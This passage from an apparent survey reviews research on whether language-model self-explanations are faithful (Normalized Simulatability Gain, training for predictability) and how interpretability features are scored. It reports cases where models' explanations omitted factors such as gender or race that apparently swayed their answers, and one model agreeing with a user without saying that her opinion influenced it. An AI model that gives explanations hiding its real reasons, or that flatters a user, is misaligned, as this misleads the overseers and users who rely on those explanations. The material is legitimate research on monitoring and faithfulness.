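*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this test to LLM explanations with two measures. Precision is how often an observer correctly guesses the model's answers to follow-up questions, counting only questions that the explanation allows them to answer. Generality is how varied those questions are. Explanations from the leading models of the time often led people to guess wrongly. Simulatability also did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

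High precision can also come from easy questions. If nearly everyone would guess the model's answer anyway, the explanation has contributed little. An evaluator therefore needs to know how well the observer predicts the model's answers without the explanation.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues built that comparison into a metric called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

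1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The evaluator selects a similar question, the counterfactual.
3. A second language model, the predictor, reads the first question and answer and guesses how the model will answer the counterfactual.
4. The predictor makes the same guess with the explanation included.
5. The model under test answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each guess was right.

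If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 guesses right without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 guesses out of a possible 30, so NSG is 9/30 = 0.30. If the predictor had started with 50 right, the same gain would give an NSG of 9/50 = 0.18. An NSG of 1 means the predictor got every guess right with the explanations, 0 means the number of right guesses stayed the same, and a negative score means it fell.

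The result depends heavily on the counterfactuals. If they differ too much from the original question, the predictor needs knowledge that no explanation of the first answer would contain. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea one. That doesn't help anyone predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, unless they know what weight it would give for the bill. Editing one concept at a time can create impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried this on medical records, one edit produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after the age of 40.

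They instead looked for pairs of similar records in existing datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees leaving their jobs. They sorted numbers such as age into bands, turned each record into a short description, and paired records that differed in at most two features. The model then had to predict an outcome, such as whether a patient had heart disease. A seventh dataset contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. The claim that the pairs come from real data is only partly true, because the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the dilemmas.

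They tested 18 models with 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the results for some of the 18 models.

| Model | Correct guesses without explanation | Correct guesses with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
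| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Averaged across tasks, explanations from all 18 models improved prediction, with NSG between 11% and 37%. NSG varied widely between tasks, and was 43% on the diabetes records but only 6% on the driving dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made prediction worse. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma had an NSG of −30% on the dilemmas.

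No explanation could have raised every score to 100%, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and estimated the highest NSG each could reach. It was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, more than double their actual scores, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### Explanations that mislead

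Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were *highly misleading*, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B and about 8% for GPT-5.2. The label is a little too strong, because the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong even without the explanation.

In one driving dilemma, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into a crossing. A reader would expect the same choice if the men and women changed places, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar explanation.

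In both versions, both models picked the option that killed the men, which suggests that gender influenced them, though neither explanation gave it as a reason. But each model answered each version only once, so the switch could also be chance. Running each version 50 times, as Matton and colleagues did with their edited questions, would distinguish gender's influence from chance.

In another case from the income records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 a year, and called her occupation the dominant factor. When the record described a Black, divorced woman in the same job, the model predicted that she earned less. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Changing two features at once can reveal interactions that single edits miss, but it makes a failure harder to diagnose. Here, the result doesn't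 show which feature mattered, or whether only the combination did.

Across all the income records, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed. On the breast cancer records, they were 1.8 times as common when radiation therapy changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures on these tasks come from difficulty in describing how relevant features affect the decision, rather than from concealing social bias.

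### Does better prediction mean that the explanation is faithful?

An explanation can improve prediction without describing how the model decided. For example, a lender's model might rely on an applicant's postcode while its explanations always mention income. If richer applicants live in certain postcodes, a predictor who believes the explanations will usually guess the model's decisions correctly. Changing only the postcode would reveal that the explanations are wrong. Comparing pairs of real records is less likely to reveal this, because income and postcode tend to vary together.

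Explanations might also help by supplying general information about heart disease or staff turnover. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in all five families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, with an NSG of 35.9% for their own explanations and 31.7% for the replacements, and smallest for the Gemma models, at 35.0% and 33.2%. The replacements therefore provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

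One example shows where the extra benefit can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasised her low salary and junior position given her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had a higher degree and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

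Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions, but their experiment doesn't establish that. Each replacement explanation came from another model explaining its own answer. That model wasn't asked to explain the tested model, or shown how the tested model had answered other questions. A model that associates short tenure with resignations may mention tenure in its explanation and also respond to it in the next case. Its explanation would then be accurate without the model having examined its own calculations. A stronger control would give an outside model many of the tested model's answers and ask it to work out the pattern.

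The success of the replacements doesn't prove that most of the information is generic either. Models trained on similar text may decide in similar ways, so one model's explanation can describe another fairly well.

Without explanations, the predictors expected the answer to change too often, and some of the improvement may have come from correcting this bias. When the model kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Any text that made the first answer sound well founded might have this effect, whether or not it was faithful. A useful comparison would be a rule that always predicts no change.

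The score also depends on the predictor's ability. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, which removed about 34% of its errors. They raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2%, which removed about 23% of its errors. A stronger predictor can predict more correctly without an explanation, so the same explanation adds less. The five predictors ranked the 18 models fairly similarly, with an agreement score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rankings are more reliable than the exact percentages.

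Low scores are ambiguous too, because a predictor may fail to use a faithful explanation. For the Qwen 3 models, the chain of thought was less helpful than the explanation written for the user. It may have been less faithful, but it was also longer, averaging 722 words against 135, and only the explanation came with an instruction to identify the important factors. In another driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had arbitrarily picked one of two equally bad outcomes. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it couldn't help anyone predict the next choice.

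All these results come from short descriptions with two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, where NSG was only 9% and 3%. The test is harder to define for longer outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* gives the example of a model that says a news summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording. An evaluator could ask for predictions about specific properties of the text, but the result would depend on the properties chosen. It is unknown how well NSG would work for a long report or a day of work by a coding agent.

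### Do people benefit as much as language models?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with people and language models as observers. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Hong and Roth varied the questions in seven ways. Language models wrote three sets of variations, and the other four followed fixed rules, such as changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact.

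On average, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker observer model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The observers did not have to guess every time, so part of this gain may come from answering more often. The kind of variation on which explanations helped most also differed between the two. For example, explanations helped the stronger observer little when the variation added a fact, because it already did relatively well on those questions without them.

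People gained much less. In a study with 28 participants who read GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The NSG formula would give a score of about 5%. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

The participants' comments help explain these results. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, but misled participants when they contained a convincing but irrelevant detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

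The language model used as an observer made the same guess as the human participants only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. High simulatability for a language model is therefore weak evidence that a person could predict the explained model's behaviour. Hong and Roth also state that an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful.

### Passing one model's reasoning to another

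An explanation can also help a reader reach the same conclusion as its author. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* with five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took one model's chain of thought, had another language model delete any explicit statement of the answer, and inserted the rest into a different reasoning model as if it were that model's own reasoning. On 100 medical calculations, the models agreed with one another 25% of the time with no reasoning and up to 66% of the time when given the same reasoning.

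This kind of agreement is different from simulatability, which measures how well the second model can predict what the first will do with a new patient. Here the second model answers the same question as the first, and may do so by completing a nearly finished calculation. The test shows that the written reasoning leads readers to a particular answer, but not that the first model reached its own answer that way.

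It also rewards shared mistakes, and the models often converged on the same wrong answer. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b was 45% without any reasoning and fell to 24% when it was given reasoning from the smallest model. Pal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do better on these calculations. After this training, the models that read its reasoning agreed with one another 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%.

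In a survey, 15 researchers gave higher clarity ratings to the explanations that produced more agreement among the models. This is weak evidence of a general link, since the comparison covered only four sources of explanations. Still, it raises the possibility that agreement between models measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### Training models to be predictable

If simulatability is a good metric, training a model to improve it should produce better explanations. Hase and Potts tried this. They ran a model with and without a planted cue, then asked a second language model to read the reasoning from the run with the cue and predict the first model's answer without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence. Training then favoured reasoning that led to correct predictions and discouraged reasoning that didn't.

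For gpt-oss-120b on sentence pairs, the share of cue-driven answers that the observer could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one test, a user asked whether eating her husband's last donut was morally unacceptable, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without saying her opinion had affected its answer. After training, it argued that most people would consider the act unacceptable, said it would adjust its answer to match her view, and then agreed with her.

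Progress was much smaller without planted cues. When a language model wrote ordinary variations on the questions, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the increase came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, rather than from better explanations. In a separate experiment with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, training raised a combined score for detections and false alarms from 34% to 72% for cues that supported an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. The benefits also didn't carry over between planted cues and ordinary variations. The models had learned to report particular kinds of influence, which is useful for monitoring those influences but isn't a general ability to explain themselves.

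### Do larger models give more faithful explanations?

Studies disagree about whether explanations become more faithful as models grow, and they also measure different things.

| Study | What counts as better | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | Mentioning inserted words that changed the answer | 75 models, up to 72 billion parameters | Larger models did better within each family |
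| Mayne and colleagues | Helping a predictor | 18 models in five families | Improvement among small models, no clear trend among the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models |
| Hase and Potts | Revealing whether a cue mattered | Three Qwen models, 4 to 235 billion parameters | The smallest and largest both scored 35% before training |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Using the same input words for the answer and the explanation | 11 open models | No clear difference |
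| Matton and colleagues | Citing the concepts with the largest effects | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The oldest model scored highest, with wide margins of error |
| Lanham and colleagues | Depending on the written reasoning | Models up to 175 billion parameters | Larger models depended on it less |

The choice of metric explains some of the disagreement, including the opposite trends that Siegel and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues found. In a more direct comparison, on the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose from 24% at 4 billion parameters to 36% at 32 billion, but Hase and Potts found no overall gain from 4 to 235 billion. The two studies used different versions of the models, and one tested ordinary records while the other tested planted cues, so the difference in results may come from the tasks as well as the metrics.

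The range of model sizes in a study matters too. In the Gemma 3 family, NSG doubled between 1 and 4 billion parameters and then stayed roughly level. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very small models explain themselves badly and that size matters little once a model is modestly capable. If so, a study that includes very small models could find a strong trend where a study of only large models finds none.

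Even within one metric, the trend can depend on the baseline. When the baseline without explanations also left out the model's first answer, the smallest Qwen model went from the lowest gain in its family to the highest. That model gave nearly the same answer to every question, so seeing one answer with its explanation helped the predictor a lot.

The subject of the questions may matter as much as the metric. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense tasks, while Matton and colleagues used questions about social stereotypes, on which developers train models to avoid certain answers. On the stereotype questions, GPT-4o's explanations more often left out the effect of safety training, while GPT-3.5's more often left out social bias. Leaving out social bias may be worse, even though GPT-3.5 scored higher. GPT-3.5 also scored highest on medical exam questions, at 0.50 against 0.34 for GPT-4o and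 0.30 for Claude, but with only 30 questions the margins of error again overlapped.

Differences in training can also look like effects of model size. Mayne and colleagues measured NSG at successive stages of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models. At a fixed size, the score stayed flat or fell while the model learned to predict text, then rose during the later training that turned it into an assistant. More reasoning before the answer improved the score slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not improve it for GPT-5.2.

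## Can language models score descriptions of millions of internal features?

To check whether a model really carried the one in a sum, a researcher has to find out what its internal activity represents. This is hard to learn from individual neurons, the units in the network that each produce a number for every token, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things and one short description rarely fits.

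A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites this activity in a form that is easier to describe. Let x be the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A basic SAE turns x into a much longer list h, then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise

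‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises activity in h, so that only a few entries are above zero for any one token. Researchers call each entry a feature, which is active when the entry is above zero. These features describe the model's internal state, unlike the input features that LIME and SHAP score.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on one layer of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model. The SAE turned 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, about 160 of which were active for each token. Some SAEs have millions of features. At five minutes per description, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to check a million. Researchers therefore use language models to write the descriptions and to score them, an approach known as *automated interpretability*.

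### From activity to a description

The approach began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and then score its own descriptions. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly, and that just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

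Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the approach to SAEs:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, give a language model 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to another language model, the scorer, along with new excerpts, and test whether it can tell where the feature is active.

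One feature was active in excerpts that included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". It was described as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often a return or reversal. Given this description, a good scorer should predict that the feature is active on other phrases about going back and inactive on a list of frozen pizzas and snacks.

The choice of excerpts affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts with the strongest activity, the descriptions were specific but fitted weaker activity less well. Sampling excerpts from the whole range of activity could make a description too broad.

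### The four scores

Bills and colleagues introduced *simulation*. The scorer predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Paulo and colleagues introduced two simpler tests. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole excerpts and picks out those that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description.

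EleutherAI, the research group behind that work, gives an example of how the scores differ. A feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the feature's description is just "the word 'stop'", and the evaluator tests that description on four texts.

| Text | Is the feature active? | Does the description fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | Yes, on "stop" | Yes |
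| She won't stop talking | Yes, on "stop" | Yes |
| The bus stop was empty | No | Yes |
| He ate lunch early | No | No |

For detection, the scorer is right about both active texts and one of the two inactive ones, so its *balanced accuracy*, the average of 100% and 50%, is 0.75. Fuzzing gives the same result if the evaluator marks "stop" in the third text and "lunch" in the fourth. For simulation, the scorer predicts activity on every "stop" and nowhere else, which gives a correlation of 0.79 over the 17 words. With only the first two texts, the correlation would be 1, and the evaluator would not discover that the description was too broad.

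*Purity* tests for a different fault, in which the feature also responds to things the description leaves out. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) have the scorer rate how clearly ordinary texts express the described concept. They drop the borderline texts and rank the rest by the feature's activity. Suppose four texts have activities of 9, 7, 6 and 2, and the description fits only the texts at 9 and 6. Counting down from the top, one text out of one fits at the first match, and two out of three fit at the second. The average of 1 and 2/3 gives a purity of 0.83.

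A description can score well on one metric and badly on another. Puri and colleagues examined published descriptions of neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the rest of the sample.

Cost was the main reason for the simpler tests. Paulo and colleagues estimated that, at 2024 prices, detection or fuzzing would cost $600 to $700 per 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer, while the cheapest form of simulation would cost $3,600. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. All three scores therefore partly agree with human judgement, but none could replace it for a single feature.

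### Does the same feature get the same score twice?

Researchers use these scores to argue that one SAE design produces more understandable features than another. This argument holds only if the scores don't depend too much on how the evaluator ran the test. Van der Ben and colleagues checked this on Apertus and Pythia-160M (160 million parameters), aiming to test 250 features from one layer of each model. They computed all four scores while varying one choice at a time: the source of the text (mixed text, web pages, Wikipedia or computer code), the ten excerpts drawn at random from the 100 on which each feature was most active, the model that wrote the description, and the description's wording.

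To measure consistency, they used the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one random draw. If they get the same scores on a second draw, the ICC is 1. If they instead get 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, the average score is unchanged but the estimated ICC is −0.33. A negative estimate means the features' averages differ by less than random variation would normally produce. Values above 0.75 usually count as good and values below 0.5 as poor.

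The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

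Detection was the most stable score overall, but it was still unreliable when the text changed. Some variation is reasonable, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the score also varied a great deal between random samples from the same source, which it shouldn't.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs and estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in scores. Design accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of model and score. In the detailed results for the eighth, detection on Apertus, design accounted for 15% (11% in the main text) and the source of text for 46%. In every combination, at least one of the evaluator's choices mattered more than design. So if two papers used different texts, a higher score in one is weak evidence that its SAE is better.

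Average scores can hide how much individual features' scores change from one draw to another. With 250 features, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten lists from two draws shared about that many features, or fewer. This matters because researchers often pick a few high-scoring features to study or to control the model with.

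Simulation scores can vary widely even when the descriptions hardly change. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score stayed at 0.65. Comparing the wording of descriptions therefore can't show whether the scores are stable.

Some of the instability may be specific to this experiment. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. Averages over more than 200 features shouldn't differ that much by chance, so something about each draw, such as the choice of test texts, probably shifted many scores together. That would lower the ICC, but it would change the features' ranking only if it affected some features more than others. With the published simulation prompt, the model also gives one number per text instead of one per token, which makes the test coarser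 than the original.

The poor results for fuzzing also call for caution. Its average scores on Pythia were only 0.53 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so there was little difference between features to measure. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing matched human judgments better than the other scores did, which suggests that fuzzing's reliability depends on how the evaluator builds the test.

Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed, but *C2R* (2026), a study of a new SAE training method, compared GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 as scorers on a test similar to detection. The two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, so switching between two capable scorers may matter less than changing the text.

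The simplest remedy is to repeat the evaluation on several random draws. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating a score with caution if its ICC is below 0.5 or if its top features overlap by less than twice the chance rate. Averaging scores across draws can also help. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five draws would raise detection's ICC on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.52. Averaging can't help simulation or purity in this experiment, because their ICCs were around zero.

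### A high score without the description

A score can be perfectly stable and still reveal little about the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed this with fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features and their descriptions. The sample contained 1,001 evaluations of 500 randomly chosen features from the smallest GPT-2 model. Each evaluation normally used twenty active excerpts and five inactive ones.

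Neuronpedia's software cut each excerpt to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so in 91.3% of the active excerpts the most active token was the ninth, the middle one. The software almost always marked the middle token in active excerpts and almost never in inactive ones. Chen tried a rule that accepts an excerpt whenever the middle token is marked, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that scored the same excerpts using the descriptions reached 0.838.

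Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and inferred which version Neuronpedia had used. The version affects where the marks fall in inactive excerpts. If they fall at random, the rule's balanced accuracy drops to 0.880, and it beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 evaluations, which could easily be chance. But another rule reaches 0.969 by only counting the marks, so it doesn't depend on where they fall. Inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average, and active ones had 1.9.

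The language models may not have been using the shortcut. Chen looked for excerpts on which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and found 16 for each of three scorers. In 11 of them, the feature was active but the middle token was unmarked, and each scorer correctly accepted 9 or 10. In the other 5, the feature was inactive but the middle token was marked, and the scorers correctly rejected them all. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the scorers rarely followed this cue. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, since they did somewhat better on features for which counting marks also worked well.

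The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software no longer centres the excerpts by default, which removes one shortcut. It leaves another, because it marks the same position in every inactive excerpt. On test items that Chen built with this version, a rule based on that position reached a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

OpenAI's neuron data also allows a shortcut, because each neuron's file lists the five texts with the strongest activity first. Predicting activity on only those five texts gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the texts, so it couldn't have used this shortcut, but the comparison shows that a correlation of 0.160 proves little by itself.

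To test whether a scorer could do well without such cues, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random positions. On 49 features, a commercial decision model called Jev had an average simulation score of 0.331. When Chen gave each feature another feature's description, the score fell to 0.013. Always predicting activity at the same position scored at most 0.015. An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the wrong ones. Both scorers were therefore using information in the descriptions.

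For the same features, Jev's average was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and 0.331 on the random passages. The excerpts were also shorter and had a different mix of active and inactive text, so the shortcut may not account for the whole difference. Feature rankings on the two sets were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73. Chen's test didn't show that the shortcut had put features in the wrong order, but with 49 features and one scorer, it could have missed a partial reordering.

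Training a scorer on such data makes the danger clearer. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict where features are active. It scored 0.526 on new features, but the same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, so most of what it learned did not depend on the descriptions.

Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description. A test with shuffled descriptions is just as useful, because it changes only the descriptions and keeps the texts and marks the same. Evaluators can also remove the cues by cutting texts at random positions and by marking inactive excerpts in the same pattern as active ones. Chen proved that matching the marks would reduce any rule based only on them to chance, but hasn't built such a test.

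### What a high score leaves out

A high detection score doesn't show that a feature is active on all the text its description fits. Suppose a feature described as "harmful requests" has a high score, and a company uses it as an alarm for such requests. The scorer was tested on telling text that activates the feature from randomly chosen text that doesn't, and random text contains few harmful requests. The feature could miss many harmful requests without the test revealing it.

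Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, but no description of the feature, and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of those ten texts that activate it. For one feature, the excerpts were about watermelons, so the new texts were too.

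The test covered 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE trained on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check the quality of the new texts, people who didn't know where each text came from compared 62 that had failed to activate their feature with the original excerpts. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, and gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating excerpts.

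About 94% of the high-scoring features therefore passed the halfway mark, which is reassuring, but the sample favours simple features. Tian and colleagues excluded almost 80% of the features they had sampled, because those features were rare or stopped responding when the excerpts were shortened. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. One known cause is that a general feature can fail to activate on text that a more specific feature covers. A feature for mathematics, for example, may be inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature. Making an SAE larger can thus improve its descriptions while causing each feature to miss more of the text it should detect.

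The scores also don't measure whether a feature affects the model's output. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in its neuron descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested those descriptions and found that even the ones in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

A feature that is easy to describe may also be poor for controlling the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with how well amplifying its features steered the model's writing. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where chance is 50%. When they selected the features with the largest effect on the model's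 next-token probabilities, the correlation disappeared.

### Testing a feature's effect on the output

Researchers can test a feature's effect by amplifying it while the model writes. Puri and colleagues have the model continue ordinary texts with the feature switched off and at several other strengths, and a scorer judges how many continuations express the described concept. If R₀ is the share with the feature switched off and R the highest share at any strength, then

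faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

For example, if 10% of continuations express the concept with the feature switched off and 55% do at the best setting, the score is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a multiple-choice version. A language model reads text written with the target feature amplified and text written with each of two random features amplified, then picks the text that matches the description. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The random features are a useful control because amplifying any feature strongly enough can make the text strange.

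Paulo and colleagues' version measures how much easier it is for a language model to guess the description after reading the altered text than after reading normal text. They say features should be compared at the same intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word, which is trivial to describe. They found a feature that made the model write words related to reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs. On average, features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this output test. A low score on an input-based test may therefore mean that the evaluator described the feature's inputs when it should have described its effect on the output.

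Describing a feature's inputs and outputs separately would avoid that mistake. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that does this and revises its descriptions after testing them. In their example, a feature is active on words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely", so neither "cats" nor "affection" fully describes it. The inputs and outputs had different meanings in 70.7% of the features for which the agent found reliable descriptions of both.

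To be this thorough, the agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature, more than 40 times what Paulo and colleagues needed to score a feature by detection. At that rate, a million features would take 758 billion tokens. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) also reports that its output-based scores were fairly noisy. It would be sensible to use detection on the whole set and save output tests for the features that someone intends to rely on.

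### Scoring features without descriptions

A description may score low because the feature responds to nothing recognisable or because the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, distinguish these cases by leaving out the description. They give the evaluator five excerpts, four of which activate the feature, and ask which is the odd one out. If the feature responds to something recognisable, the evaluator should find it more often than the 20% expected by chance.

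Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 56 features from a 135-million-parameter model, and were right 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs. They also tried a method that needs much less compute, which uses a small model to check whether the activating excerpts have similar meanings, but its correlation with their results was only 0.48. The small model processes the excerpt as a whole, and its output depends little on which token activated the feature.

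The intruder test could have shortcuts too. Paulo and Belrose mark about the same number of tokens in every excerpt, so counting marks is less helpful for finding the intruder. But the marks in the intruder fall on random tokens, so it might stand out because words like "of" and "the" are marked. Testing a rule that looks only at the marked words would show how much this matters.

A test that leaves out the description can show that a feature has a recognisable pattern, but an auditor who wants to know whether "harmful requests" is the right label still has to test the label. One way to do that is with natural language autoencoders, which try to rebuild a model's internal activity from a written description. Chen also notes that automated scores can be high even for SAEs built on networks with random parameters, so a clear pattern may not be something the model learned.

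## Can descriptions of internal states be tested by what they recover?

With an SAE, the reader has to combine the descriptions of many separate features. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes a model's whole internal state in one short text. Researchers have no correct text to compare this description with, but they can check whether the original state can be rebuilt from it, or whether it helps an investigator find something already known to be in the model.

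### From numbers to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to translate its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, into English and back. The pair is a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), and it works as follows:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
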